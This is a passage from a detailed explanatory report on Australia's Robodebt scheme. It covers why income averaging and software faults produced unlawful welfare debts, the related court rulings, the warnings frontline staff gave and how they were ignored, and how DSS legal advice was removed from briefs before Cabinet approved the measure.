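Whiteford's figures measure stability over a full financial year, so they do not apply directly when an employer reported a shorter period. Averaging over six weeks of regular shifts could be quite accurate. But about half of the ATO's income records covered a full year.

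DHS and DSS should also have expected recipients' incomes to vary. Whiteford points out that since 1980 governments had amended social security law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Working Credit was one of these measures. Averaging then produced wrong debts for people who took irregular work.

### Errors caused by the software

Some debts were wrong because the software failed, and this could happen even when averaging was harmless. For example, someone might earn exactly $400 every fortnight at McDonald's for a year, receive Newstart throughout, and declare all their earnings. Dividing the employer's total of $10,400 by 26 gives the correct $400.

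If the system fails to match the two names for the employer, it counts two jobs and an income of $800 a fortnight. The reduction rises from $162.60 to $402.60, and the person appears to have been overpaid $240 a fortnight, or $6,240 over the year.

The system's other software faults could produce a false debt even for someone whose wages were the same every fortnight. DHS could fix those faults with better name matching and testing, but testing could not recover a person's fortnightly earnings from a yearly total.

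### What the law required

An official's decision that someone owed an averaged debt could be unlawful even if the amount happened to be right, because the decision is separate from the debt itself.

The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), a case about a grocery worker on Youth Allowance, explains when a welfare debt exists and what an official must do before demanding payment. Under section 1222A of the Social Security Act 1991, a benefit payment is a debt only where the Act expressly makes it one. Under section 1223(1), a debt arises automatically when a person receives a payment they were not entitled to. DHS therefore could not create a debt by sending a letter. Before DHS issued a notice demanding payment, an official had to form an opinion that the person owed a debt of a specific amount. The official had to do this reasonably, from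 the information available and with a correct understanding of the law.

A person's debt was the difference between what Centrelink had paid them and what the Act entitled them to receive. Calculating it required assigning income to the correct fortnight, a rule that also appears in the Department of Social Services' policy guide. An official who knew only that someone had earned $20,800 in a year could not apply this rule, and so could not reasonably conclude that the person owed $5,233.80.

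This was still true when a recipient did not reply, because an official could not tell from silence what the person had earned in a particular fortnight five years earlier.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement of a class action over Robodebt and set out when a decision to raise a debt was invalid. For payments that depended on fortnightly income, a decision was invalid if the government relied solely on averaged ATO data to assume that a person had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported, without other evidence, such as evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount. Justice Murphy found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people.

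The declaration did not rule out averaging where other evidence supported it. If a shop assistant's contract showed the same hours every week, dividing their total income evenly across the fortnights would be a reasonable way to find their fortnightly income. The Solicitor-General's 2019 advice had been stricter about dates. According to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, the advice required evidence of consistent income over periods that exactly matched those the employer had declared to the ATO.

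### How exact did the evidence have to be?

*Chaplin* raised the harder problem of what officials should do when good records still leave some doubt. Matthew Chaplin received $2,804.02 in Youth Allowance in 2014–15 while working irregular shifts. He mistakenly reported his pay after tax instead of before tax, and for working weeks that did not line up with his Centrelink fortnights. His payslips showed his pay and hours for each week but not the days he worked, so some of his wages could have belonged to either of two fortnights.

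Chaplin argued that officials had to leave those wages out altogether. Justice Kennett, dissenting in the lower court, had agreed. Kennett thought the Act gave one correct answer for each person, whatever evidence an official had, and that officials could not count income when they could not tell in which fortnight the person had earned it.

In June 2026 the High Court unanimously rejected the argument. It held that if officials could not tell when Chaplin had earned the money, they had to count it in the fortnight he received it. His debt of $806.16 therefore stood. The judges added that the Act should not be read as requiring extensive inquiries, and that people should not benefit from failing to provide required information.

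These remarks help officials who work from imperfect records, but they do not justify Robodebt's averaging. Officials could tell from Chaplin's payslips that he had received $473.55 on 14 August 2014, but they cannot tell from a yearly total when a person earned or received the money. The ruling concerned the law before 7 December 2020, when an amendment to the fortnight rule took effect. It did not deal with income apportionment, a separate practice in which officials spread the amounts on payslips across fortnights.

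### The letters and the ten per cent penalty

In its Robodebt letters, DHS did not say that it was using its formal power to require information under section 192 of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, or any other power. It used phrases such as "You need to tell us", which read like a legal demand, but according to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, nobody seems to have considered what legal basis DHS had for asking.

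This also affected the penalty fee, which DHS could charge only if the person had broken the law, such as by failing to report income without an excuse. Failing to answer a letter that did not invoke a legal power did little to prove that. DHS needed evidence of what the person had earned and declared years earlier, while on benefits.

In most cases DHS had only the average. The Royal Commission found that later internal legal advice seemed to assume that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. That reasoning is circular. In the first example, the person reported correctly every fortnight, and the only sign of a breach is the $800 that DHS's own formula produced. DHS would have charged a penalty of $523.38 on that basis. The Royal Commission said the penalty needed compelling evidence, because charging it meant concluding that someone had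 broken the law.

In 2017, at the Ombudsman's request, DHS stopped adding the fee automatically and more clearly invited people to explain themselves. Gizmodo Australia quotes Glenn's concern that people might have had no proper chance to give a reasonable excuse, for instance because they never received the first letter or did not realise that an excuse could spare them the fee. The new process was fairer, but DHS still assumed that there had been a breach to excuse.

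### The case of Deanna Amato

Deanna Amato, a local government worker, brought the test case on these questions in the Federal Court. She received Austudy in 2012. She later told the Royal Commission that she had worked full-time for the first six months of the 2011–12 financial year and then stopped to study. The Canberra Times' *irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports that Centrelink had averaged her income for the year across 26 fortnights. Much like the worker in the first example, she had wages in one half of the year and benefits in the other.

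Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, describes what happened next in its *Explainer* (2019). Centrelink concluded that she had misreported her income from April to June 2012. It sent eight letters to her old address, which she had no duty to update because she was no longer on benefits. When she did not reply, it raised a debt of $2,754, including a ten per cent penalty. She learned of the debt only after Centrelink had taken her whole tax refund of $1,709.87.

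After Amato filed her case, Centrelink used its legal powers to ask her former employer and her bank about her earnings. It then decided that it had overpaid her by $1.48, rather than the amount of about $2,750 it had originally demanded.

The government conceded on 25 November 2019 that the averaged debt, the penalty and the seizure of the tax refund had all been unlawful. Two days later, Justice Davies made orders with both sides' consent. According to a later summary by the Federal Court of Australia, the orders declared the demand invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not show that Amato owed a debt of that amount. The government also agreed to pay $92 in interest.

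The government conceded, so no judge heard a full argument for averaging, and the orders concerned only one person. But the government chose not to defend the method at a hearing due the following week. In its July 2020 defence to the class action, it admitted the same point about averaged debts in general.

### Could averaging be defended?

DHS told the Ombudsman in 2018 that averaged data was the "best available evidence" and that it used averaging only when people had not taken the opportunity to provide information. A recipient who withholds payslips should not escape a real debt. But DHS obtained better evidence from Amato's employer and bank as soon as it used its powers to ask, so the averaged figure was only the best evidence it already had. Even when nothing better exists, the best available evidence may be too weak to prove a debt.

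In 2017, a DSS lawyer said DHS could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no legislation or case to support this. Averaging was not a last resort in Amato's case, because DHS had not contacted her employer or her bank before raising the debt. She also had no real opportunity to respond, since all eight letters went to the wrong address.

A more technical defence relied on section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act, part of the rules for calculating Newstart. This section allows Centrelink to spread income over several fortnights if it comes from regular payments that are each for a period longer than a fortnight and are reasonably predictable in timing and amount. For example, if an employer pays someone $3,000 at the end of each month, it makes sense to treat the money as income for the whole month.

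A PAYG total does not show how often the employer paid the wages or whether they were predictable. DHS could not tell whether the provision applied without the information it had stopped collecting. Amato was on Austudy, which has its own calculation rules, and in any case her wages stopped halfway through the year. Parliament had made exceptions for particular kinds of payment, which suggests it did not intend officials to average everything else.

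The government's remaining argument in the class action was that many people had been overpaid, and that some of them owed money under section 1223(1) even though it had used an invalid method to calculate how much. In principle this could be true, because a debt exists whether or not an official has calculated it properly. The parties settled in November 2020, before a court could decide whether this argument entitled the government to keep the money.

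Some of the debts in the class action did have proper evidence behind them. According to the Federal Court of Australia, about 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 members had debts based largely on payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided, and Justice Murphy thought their claims would probably fail at trial. But evidence about those people could not establish what anyone else owed. When DHS asked Amato's employer and bank, it learned that she owed $1.48.

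## What did frontline staff see and report?

Compliance officers were objecting to averaging in 2015, more than a year before the press reported on it. Officers still handled every case then, but they no longer asked employers what a person had earned.

One frontline worker testified to the Royal Commission under the pseudonym "Craig Simpson". He worked at DHS from May to December 2015, while it was introducing the new reviews. According to the news report *Robodebt royal commission*, he said that he and several colleagues soon noticed "clear and obvious examples" of income calculations based on invalid assumptions. He said managers replied that officers were there to carry out the policy, not to question it, which he took as being told to "shut up".

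Simpson also said DHS ranked officers on an office spreadsheet by how many calls they made and how many debts they raised. Managers did not tell officers what the targets were, only whether they were meeting them. Simpson saw signs of dishonesty in only a handful of cases. Most people had made mistakes in reporting their income, but he said DHS expected officers to treat everyone the same way. He also said officers got no training in dealing with people in distress. He left after about six months.

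If Simpson described the spreadsheet correctly, an officer who spent a morning establishing that someone owed nothing would have fallen behind a colleague who accepted the average. He was speaking about one workplace in one year, but the Royal Commission made a similar finding about the people running the scheme. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the finding that they measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, and did not consider whether the scheme should, or even could, go ahead.

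### Colleen Taylor's emails of January 2016

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, sent written objections to her supervisor and to the help desk for compliance staff. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, quotes her as writing that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". Taylor added that DHS was asking staff to "collude" in raising debts that should not exist, and called this "a fraudulent act".

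Taylor was saying that officers were told to disregard evidence they had in front of them, which is a more serious charge than saying that averages are imprecise. The employer's confirmation that went unused on Ms H's file was evidence of this kind.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 19 − Hearing Block 2, 13 December 2022* (2022), a list of exhibits, dates Taylor's emails to January 2016, six months before the first limited release of the online system. Their early date makes them unusually good evidence, because most staff gave their accounts in 2022 and 2023, when everyone knew that the scheme had been unlawful and hindsight may have sharpened some memories.

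### What other staff said

Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, testified in January 2023 that she and her colleagues had instructions to "just get it done", with "no care on accuracy" (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

A customer service worker whom the Royal Commission called "Ms Smith" had worked for Centrelink for more than 20 years. According to Bannister, in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, she helped a number of distressed customers and then told more senior managers that she was worried about how DHS was calculating debts. She testified that DHS responded by formally cautioning her to follow the public service's values and Code of Conduct "at all times" and by stopping her from serving customers about debts. This confused her because she believed she had only passed on customer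 feedback.

On her account, DHS treated a report about its debts as a problem with her behaviour. It also moved a worker who had noticed possible errors to where she would see fewer of them. Luke Baker, an internal review officer, testified on the same day, which InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023) gives as 9 March 2023. He said that when he raised concerns, managers assured him the system was working as intended.

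In 2024 a series of inquiries under the same Code of Conduct found that 12 current and former public servants had breached the code 97 times over Robodebt. The Australian Public Service Commission announced that two of the 12 were former secretaries of DHS.

The Community and Public Sector Union, which represented DHS staff, gave evidence in December 2022. Lisa Newman, its former deputy national president, described a department in crisis, with low morale, high turnover and many absences. This summary comes from the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*, an opinion piece by Bill Shorten. He was a minister in the Labor government, which had set up the inquiry into its opponents' scheme. Melissa Donnelly, the union's national secretary, later told The Canberra Times that every frontline worker she had spoken to thought it "obvious from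 day one" that the system would not work. She said DHS had ignored or silenced many who spoke up, and threatened some.

Workers who speak to their union about a scheme are more likely than others to have disliked it, so Donnelly's "every" is weak evidence of how widespread the objections were. The individual accounts are more useful because Simpson, Taylor, Blake and Smith did different jobs or worked at different times, and all four described managers who wanted the work done and did not want to discuss whether the debts were right.

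### Managers who objected

Some of the people who designed and ran the scheme had doubts too. In 2014 Tenille Collins, the DHS official who worked on its early design, was uneasy that the proposal was going ahead without being tested with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". Jason Ryman, the compliance director, shared these reservations but felt there was no time, according to Macdonald.

In December 2016, as press criticism grew, Collins acted on her misgivings and switched off the function that automatically raised debts against people who had not answered DHS's letters. Collins testified that Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary, was "furious" when she found out and screamed at Collins for about an hour. She also said that Golightly had threatened her job on numerous occasions and had told her she was not a very good public servant, usually when Collins was trying to raise a risk.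 *Robodebt royal commission* reports these details. Collins thought that DHS was rushing and might have overlooked something important, but she was not making a legal objection.

Collins believed that, some months later, DHS went back to averaging the income of people who did not respond. The Australian Public Service Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the DHS secretary, caused the averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate.

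Karen Harfield had a similar experience with Golightly. Campbell had put Harfield in charge of the rollout in late 2016, replacing Mark Withnell. Harfield was an administrator and former British police detective who knew almost nothing about income averaging. On or around 4 January 2017, she suggested to Golightly by phone that DHS declare a major incident so it could check whether the scheme's original assumptions still held. In sworn evidence quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Harfield said that Golightly immediately and angrily rejected the idea, and made clear that she expected Harfield to follow instructions and not suggest strategy.

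Golightly died in 2021, before she could answer this evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission heard from other DHS officers who had worked under her, and none disagreed with Harfield's account of how she managed people. But Golightly's emails from the same week show that she did want information. On 7 January she asked senior colleagues for data to prove that the system was working, and for data that "might indicate that there is a problem". The next day she set out how she thought the system found discrepancies and calculated debts, and asked whether she had understood it correctly. She was the deputy secretary responsible for the system, and she was still checking her basic understanding of it four months after its full release and a year after Taylor's emails.

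### The whistleblower account of January 2017

On 10 January 2017 the Minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, learned that a long-serving Centrelink worker had spoken to a journalist. The worker handled income reviews, and said that colleagues had warned DHS that computer matching would produce incorrect debts. A summary of the whistleblower's account, which the Royal Commission describes in the extracts published by Self Employed Australia, listed five main causes of error:

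- The system counted income twice when it failed to identify an employer or a type of income correctly.
- It included income that the law told DHS to leave out.
- It miscalculated how much Centrelink had paid the person.
- DHS added the ten per cent recovery fee in cases where it did not apply.
- DHS gave compliance officers directions that made it harder for them to correct errors.

The first three are errors of calculation, and Glenn's investigation later confirmed the double counting.

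The fifth cause made the others harder to fix. The whistleblower said officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence the recipient or the employer had already provided. Taylor had made much the same complaint a year earlier about the version run by officers. If both were right, DHS kept the restriction when it changed versions, and officers could not use evidence already on file to catch even an obvious mistake.

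The list of five did not include averaging itself, so DHS could have corrected everything on it and still raised wrong debts against people with irregular work.

Tudge dictated comments for the journalist less than 15 minutes after hearing about the whistleblower. The Royal Commission found that none of them dealt with incorrect debts. He could not have established in that time whether the claims were true, although he emailed Campbell the same day to ask her to call him about them. The media statement in response called the claims "incorrect" and did not mention any known faults. The Royal Commission described this response as "specious", because DHS later added a manual check, tacitly confirming some of what staff had reported.

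Tudge took an interest in how the system worked. In a long phone call on 7 January, he questioned Golightly about what DHS had automated and when it used to check with employers. Two days later he rang her to suggest letting people enter the after-tax pay shown on their bank statements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission observed that most complaints at the time were about how hard it was to deal with DHS, and that Tudge concentrated on fixing this. But an easier online system could not help people who had no payslips or had never received the letter. The Royal Commission found that Tudge also knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices, including some based on averaging.

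### Taylor's letter to the secretary

On 25 January 2017 Campbell sent staff a message about the online system. According to The Canberra Times, she told them that DHS was still assessing income, and calculating and recovering debts, in the same way as before. Taylor knew this was wrong. In February she wrote directly to Campbell, under the heading "Respectful correction", and introduced herself as a loyal employee of many years who had only ever raised concerns in-house. She told Campbell that others were misleading her, and that in the last 18 months there had been "a very dramatic change" in how compliance staff assessed income and calculated debts.

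The exhibit list of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme has a forwarded copy of this email just before her January 2016 emails, with consecutive document numbers. DHS managers therefore probably had both sets of warnings together.

Campbell's sentence could be defended narrowly, because the formula for averaging was old, as DHS officials repeatedly pointed out. In an email drafted for Harfield on 4 January and quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, specialist staff wrote that the method of calculating a debt had not changed. But they acknowledged that recipients now had to provide the correct information "rather than DHS sourcing it directly from the employer". On 7 January, Tudge told the Prime Minister, Malcolm Turnbull, that in July 2015 the government had made "a key methodological change" by putting more of the onus on recipients. The minister had therefore acknowledged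 the change that Taylor was describing, more than two weeks before Campbell told staff that there had been none.

DHS sent Harfield to meet Taylor. Harfield knew far less about income reviews than Taylor did. Only a month earlier, Golightly had rejected Harfield's own proposal to re-examine the scheme. Senior officials assured Taylor that they were considering her suggestions. She retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change. Averaging for people who did not respond resumed the next month.

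Taylor told the Royal Commission in December 2022 that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", according to Shorten's article for the Department of Social Services.

### Why ministers did not hear the staff's concerns

The Royal Commission found that the staff concerns and system problems of 2016 "formed no part of the briefings to the minister". Senior managers had pressed for high numbers of completed reviews, then reported those numbers to the minister as a success. He used the reports to promote the measures in public. Self Employed Australia published an extract containing this passage.

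The targets help to explain how this could happen without anyone deciding to suppress a particular complaint. Every completed review counted as progress, even if the debt was wrong. The figures did not include objections from compliance officers. To reach the secretary, an objection had to pass through a team leader and several layers of managers, ending with Golightly, all of whom were answerable for meeting the target.

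Emails from January 2017 show how little knowledge of the work reached ministers and senior officials. Barry Jackson, whose background was in property and procurement, was acting secretary while Campbell was away. On 4 January, on the advice of a general manager in the compliance division, he told Christian Porter, the minister standing in for Tudge, that the scheme was working as it should and used an approach about 30 years old. On 7 January an adviser wrote to Tudge that the ATO provided income data for every fortnight. This was untrue, and anyone who had worked with the matched records could have said so. Tudge evidently had doubts, because by the next day he was asking how the system identified discrepancies when DHS "presumably" lacked fortnightly data. His meeting with officials on 9 January left questions unanswered, including whether the ATO had fortnightly income details. This account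 comes from the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report.

Some managers thought there was little to pass on. On 8 January Withnell dismissed a critical newspaper article by the journalist Peter Martin as "premised on inaccurate information". In an attached note, Withnell wrote that a difference between the ATO's records and DHS's already suggested a debt. Taylor and the managers disagreed about this, because officers used to treat a discrepancy only as a reason to look into a case. A manager who took it as a sign of debt could see officers who wanted to keep checking as an obstacle to recovering public money.

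Senior officials gave other explanations when the public service investigated them. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), which covers inquiries into 16 people, records that many blamed unsustainable workloads. Several said their workplaces were hostile to critical analysis, or treated criticism as a delay to carrying out government policy. The taskforce also repeatedly saw very senior leaders blame colleagues, superiors and junior staff for their own inaction. It accepted that busyness was a problem, but pointed out that senior managers had the authority to set priorities and make time for careful work.

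The inquiry into Campbell found that she had failed to respond sufficiently to some whistleblower complaints she received in early 2017. It also found that she had created and allowed a culture that stopped DHS from properly considering problems with the scheme. That culture included "aggressive and abusive behaviour by a Deputy Secretary", whom the Australian Public Service Commission did not name. These findings concerned care, diligence and public service values. The inquiry did not substantiate three other allegations against her, including that she had misled Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that her conduct was not corrupt.

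### Blake's claim of mistreatment

Jeannie-Marie Blake has sued the Commonwealth in the Federal Court, alleging that her managers mistreated her. Neilson (2026), in *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment*, reports her claim that she spoke up about the scheme's "validity, unfairness and ethics". Blake alleges that in around mid-2016 she told her team leader it was wrong to average casual workers' income when staff knew it varied. She says the team leader gave her three options: carry on with the work, ask for a transfer, or find a job outside the public service.

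The rest of the claim concerns her evidence to the Royal Commission. Blake alleges that when she told a director she intended to testify, he warned her she could lose her job if she was not telling the truth. She says managers checked more of her work afterwards, and that when she asked her team leader why, he said he had "just been told to". An online retailer began selling a mug with her face and a line from her testimony, and she alleges he asked her not to bring it to the office in case it offended people. She stopped working at Services Australia in May 2023. While she was away, she says, a superior rang her about the Royal Commission's final report and told her that staff who had breached the Code of Conduct could face a warning, suspension or dismissal.

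She is seeking damages for hurt, stress and humiliation, as well as lost wages. The Commonwealth denies receiving concerns from her about the scheme's lawfulness. This denial does not necessarily contradict her account of mid-2016, since an employee can tell a team leader that a practice is wrong and unfair without calling it unlawful. The case was still under way in late July 2026, and her allegations remained unproven.

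### The recommendations on listening to staff

Two of the Royal Commission's recommendations deal directly with frontline staff. Recommendation 13.1 calls for Services Australia to set up "genuine and receptive consultation" with them when it designs and introduces new programmes. Recommendation 13.2 calls for better ways for them to give feedback in an open environment, and constructive processes for managers to review and respond to it. Recommendation 23.6 would also have senior executives at Services Australia spend some time in frontline work. Services Australia says the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, outright or in principle, in November 2023.

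Consultation during design might have helped in 2015, when Simpson and his colleagues were spotting bad assumptions within months. The feedback recommendation is less certain to help someone in Taylor's position, because managers did meet her and promise to consider her feedback. Neither recommendation 13.1 nor 13.2 lets staff bypass managers who have a stake in the programme. The Australian Public Service Commission's taskforce went further in 2024. It said agencies should have a process for employees to raise concerns outside their usual reporting line when those concerns fall short of what whistleblower and anti-corruption laws cover.

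## What legal advice did the departments have, and why was it not followed?

DSS officials had concluded by 7 November 2014 that social security law did not allow DHS to calculate debts by averaging. No minister had yet seen the proposal, and it was almost five years before the Solicitor-General gave the government much the same advice. Most of the evidence about what happened to the early advice comes from internal emails reproduced in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report.

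### DSS's advice in late 2014

DHS discussed its idea with DSS at meetings in October 2014. Two DSS officers who attended later testified that they had found it laughable, or bad enough to make them want to swear, but neither told DHS. On 31 October one of them, Mark Jones, began asking colleagues for policy and legal advice.

David Mason, an acting director in the branch responsible for means testing policy, replied on 7 November. He wrote that averaging employment income over a long period "does not accord with legislation", because the law required a fortnightly assessment. He was unsure how a DHS officer could validly decide the amount of a debt calculated this way, and could not see how DSS could defend the decision in a tribunal or court, particularly when DHS had the power to ask employers for the real figures.

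Mason warned that DSS could not let any averaged debt "reach a tribunal". If a recipient asked for a review, DHS would have to investigate the debt fully. In practice, only people who complained would have had their debts calculated properly.

Mason was a policy officer, and his colleagues wanted a lawyer's opinion too. On 12 November Murray Kimber, the DSS branch manager, told several colleagues, including Serena Wilson, that DSS would "take this off the table" and inform DHS once it had the final legal advice. Wilson became the deputy secretary responsible for social security that January.

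The legal advice took another five weeks. Simon Jordan, a DSS lawyer, sent it to Jones on 18 December, with a copy to Anne Pulford, a principal legal officer. It was a single sentence, in which Jordan wrote that a debt based on smoothing "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody at DSS told DHS about the advice before the Christmas break.

Jordan's "may not" was weaker than Mason's wording, and he gave no reasons. This made little difference inside DSS at first. On 16 January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, the DSS manager who was advising against the proposal, told Wilson the lawyers had confirmed that the method did not accord with the law. Wilson replied that she had been concerned when Malisa Golightly, her counterpart at DHS, described it, and that she would go back to Golightly.

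### What DHS knew by January 2015

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. A week later he asked Kathryn Campbell, the DHS secretary, for options to protect the integrity of welfare payments, and DHS put averaging at the top of its list.

DHS knew DSS's position by 20 January, when DSS sent its objections to Mark Withnell and another DHS official. DSS told them that the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income" and that neither current policy nor legislation supported it. It added that its lawyers had confirmed the conflict with the law.

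Jason Ryman, the DHS compliance director, disagreed with the advice. He drafted a reply arguing that there was "no legislation existing which states how a debt is to be calculated" and that DHS already averaged income when it could not get information from an employer. He then asked two colleagues, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One of them, Tenille Collins, answered that she did not think there was any. None of the three was giving legal advice, and DHS's lawyers had not considered the point.

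On 8 January, Ryman asked the legal division three questions, including whether DHS could automatically apply the ATO figures if a customer failed to act. Belinda Lewis, a DHS lawyer, answered them on 14 January, but her advice did not address whether averaging was lawful because Ryman had not asked.

Michelle Poel, a member of Ryman's team, noticed the gap. On the afternoon of 22 January she drafted a follow-up asking Lewis whether she knew of "any impediments" to applying smoothed income to a customer's record. Ryman told Poel 12 minutes later to hold on to the draft, because "we are very safe based on the policy advice we have to date". The advice he meant was a few years old. That week the DHS debt policy team had told Poel that the question belonged to the means test team.

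Whitecross had put DSS's case to Withnell in a teleconference at one o'clock that day. He told Withnell that DHS could not use averaging alone to decide that someone had been overpaid in a given fortnight, and would still have to collect other information. According to Whitecross, Withnell did not dispute this. Withnell said that DHS lacked the staff to collect the information, and that it could not reach the $1.2 billion in savings if it left out small discrepancies and people who had been on benefits for only part of the period. After the call, Whitecross expected to hear no more of the proposal.

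Instead, DHS changed how it described the proposal. At 3:59 pm Golightly sent Campbell a draft brief in which DHS said it would use "an income smoothing methodology". Half an hour later Withnell sent Golightly a new version of the attachment describing the proposal. He had deleted every reference to smoothing, averaging and the need for legislation. Golightly sent the new version to Campbell at 5:37 pm, and Campbell replied that the brief was looking much more "punchy".

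DSS tried to put the warning back. Whitecross and Kimber had realised overnight that even new legislation might not help, since Parliament would have to change the rules retrospectively for debts going back to 2010. Whitecross thought this was "pretty fatal". Golightly then asked Catherine Halbert, who was acting in Wilson's job, why DSS could not just say that the proposal needed legislation. Whitecross took Halbert's call about this as a request to tone down the comments, and did so. The shorter version still had a clear statement that the approach "would involve legislative change".

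Withnell suggested changing "would" to "may" or attributing the view to DSS. Golightly chose to attribute it. Withnell also said that DHS could carry out the measure under existing arrangements at a higher cost, presumably by having officers do more of the work. Golightly replied that they might "keep that up our sleeve" in case they needed it later.

### The minute that Morrison signed

The brief went first to Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services. Payne spoke to Golightly by phone on 2 February, and her handwritten notes include a question about what the government could do without legislating. DHS wrote several more drafts, and on 12 February Golightly signed the final one, Executive Minute B15/125, for Payne's office to send to Morrison.

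The minute was inconsistent about whether legislation needed to change. On page 2, DHS wrote that it could clean up past errors "under existing arrangements", though policy and legislative changes would significantly strengthen the work. On page 10, it wrote that DSS had "advised that legislative change would also be needed to implement this initiative". DHS had not put the word "averaging" or "smoothing" back into its description.

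Morrison signed on 20 February 2015, agreeing that the departments should develop a package of proposals and that DHS should keep working with DSS on "additional policy and legislative changes". By then, the minister had received a weakened version of the warning and endorsed a process for dealing with it.

### How the warning disappeared before Cabinet

Wilson testified that Golightly told her on about 25 February that Morrison wanted the measure implemented without legislation. Wilson consulted Kimber, then rang Golightly back and told her DSS's "bottom line" was that the government could not change how it calculated income without an amendment. Golightly died in 2021, so Wilson's is the only first-hand account of these conversations.

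DHS needed a New Policy Proposal, the document Cabinet would consider, within days. On 27 February, Withnell and Scott Britton, who ran DHS's compliance branch, met Kimber and Paul McBride at DSS. Withnell presented what he called a revised proposal. He has admitted telling them that it would not use averaging to calculate debts, and McBride remembered him saying so. Britton did not remember this and said he would have been surprised to hear it, because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the plan.

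Back at DHS, Withnell had Ryman change how the draft described the proposal, but DHS left the method itself unchanged. Ryman deleted a passage explaining that DHS would treat income as "equally distributed over the duration of employment". He replaced it with a statement that the new approach would not change how DHS assessed income or calculated overpayments. He also marked the checklist at the end to show that the proposal needed no legislation. He had the new version ready by 1:37 pm, about four hours after the meeting began.

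Some DSS officers, still uneasy, sent the new draft to David Hertzberg, a lawyer in the department's public law branch, and gave him two days to respond. On 4 March he advised that it was clear that "at least some legislative amendments will be required", and that their extent would depend on the details. His advice covered the whole compliance package, including income matching. A colleague's summary said he was unsure whether the law would support treating matched data as primary evidence.

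DSS tried to pass this on by several routes:

- On 3 March Catherine Dalton, a DSS acting director, sent Ryman a warning that legal advice was on its way. It had to go through another team with access to a secure email system, and that team did not forward it until 6 March.
- On 4 March Jones asked DSS's budget staff to tell Ryman that the checklist should mention possible amendments. Ryman does not appear to have received the message.
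- On 5 March Kimber wrote directly to Britton that the proposal needed to indicate that legislative amendments would be required. Britton acknowledged the email, and DHS did not add the words.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that Britton and Ryman might have been confident that DSS was wrong. It also considered whether they had misread separate legal advice. On 6 March DHS's budget team reported that the Australian Government Solicitor (AGS), the government's in-house law practice, had found that the proposal needed no legislation to authorise the spending. The AGS was addressing whether the government could constitutionally spend money on running the measure, not whether DHS could calculate debts by averaging. Ryman testified that he had understood the difference.

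Wilson and Kimber discussed the draft around this time. According to Wilson, they noted the assurance that nothing would change and the "no" on the checklist, and she concluded that DHS had given up averaging. Nobody had sent her Hertzberg's advice. In the remaining weeks before the Cabinet meeting, the departments exchanged many emails about costs and wording, but nobody suggested in any of them that this part of the package needed legislation.

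Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee met on 25 March 2015, with Morrison and Payne present, and had 51 proposals from the social services portfolio to consider. Ministers on the committee worked mainly from "Green briefs", summaries by the Department of Finance, and gave little attention to the underlying documents. Finance opposed the Robodebt proposal and the Prime Minister's department supported it. The committee approved it on the understanding that it required no new law. The full proposal did not mention averaging or DSS's advice.

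Four of the Royal Commission's recommendations deal with this failure. Every New Policy Proposal should include a statement on whether the measure needs legislation to be lawful, as distinct from legislation to authorise the spending. Departments should attach any legal advice on that point, state whether the AGS has reviewed and agreed with it, and use checklist wording specific enough to show who gave what advice. These rules would have exposed the confusion over the AGS advice. They might not have revealed Jordan's advice, because Withnell had told DSS that averaging was no longer part of the plan. Officials who believed him could have left the advice out because they thought it related to a different proposal.

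### Questions that DHS did not put to its lawyers

DHS went on to build the system without a legal opinion on averaging. In April 2015 its staff described the method to Emma Kate McGuirk, then a DHS director responsible for the means test. They said DHS already averaged income as a last resort, and that doing so "upfront" would reduce the burden on third parties. McGuirk supported the plan as long as customers could declare their income for each fortnight and averaging remained "the last resort". The project team recorded this as support in principle. Averaging income upfront conflicted with her second condition, but nobody seems to have gone back to her about it.

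In June 2016, a month before the first online release, Ryman's team collected its "Legal and Policy advice for OCI" in an email chain. It included an extract from DHS's own guidelines, which allowed averaging only once staff had tried everything else. The extract also warned that averaging over 12 months would give the wrong result for someone who had worked only part of the year, and reminded staff that DHS needed evidence that a legally recoverable debt existed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission called the extract a correct and clear statement of the law, and could not easily see how anyone had read it as support for averaging the income of everyone who failed to reply.

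DHS did get direct legal advice about the ten per cent recovery fee. The Ombudsman's office had asked whether adding the fee automatically would comply with the rule on reasonable excuses. Ryman referred the question to the legal division, and on 30 June 2016 Karishma Pettit advised that charging the fee automatically to people who had not responded online would not comply. DHS launched the OCI with the automatic fee the next month anyway.

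On 23 August 2016, shortly before the full release, DHS gave staff the transcript of a recorded conversation between Ryman and Collins about the new system. Staff read that "Legal Services were involved from day one" and had been supportive throughout. The lawyers had been involved, but in July 2014 John Barnett, a deputy general counsel, had raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts and suggested referring to a possible debt without quoting an amount. Ryman had commented at the time that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Frontline staff who doubted the scheme would reasonably have taken the transcript to mean that lawyers had approved the averaging.

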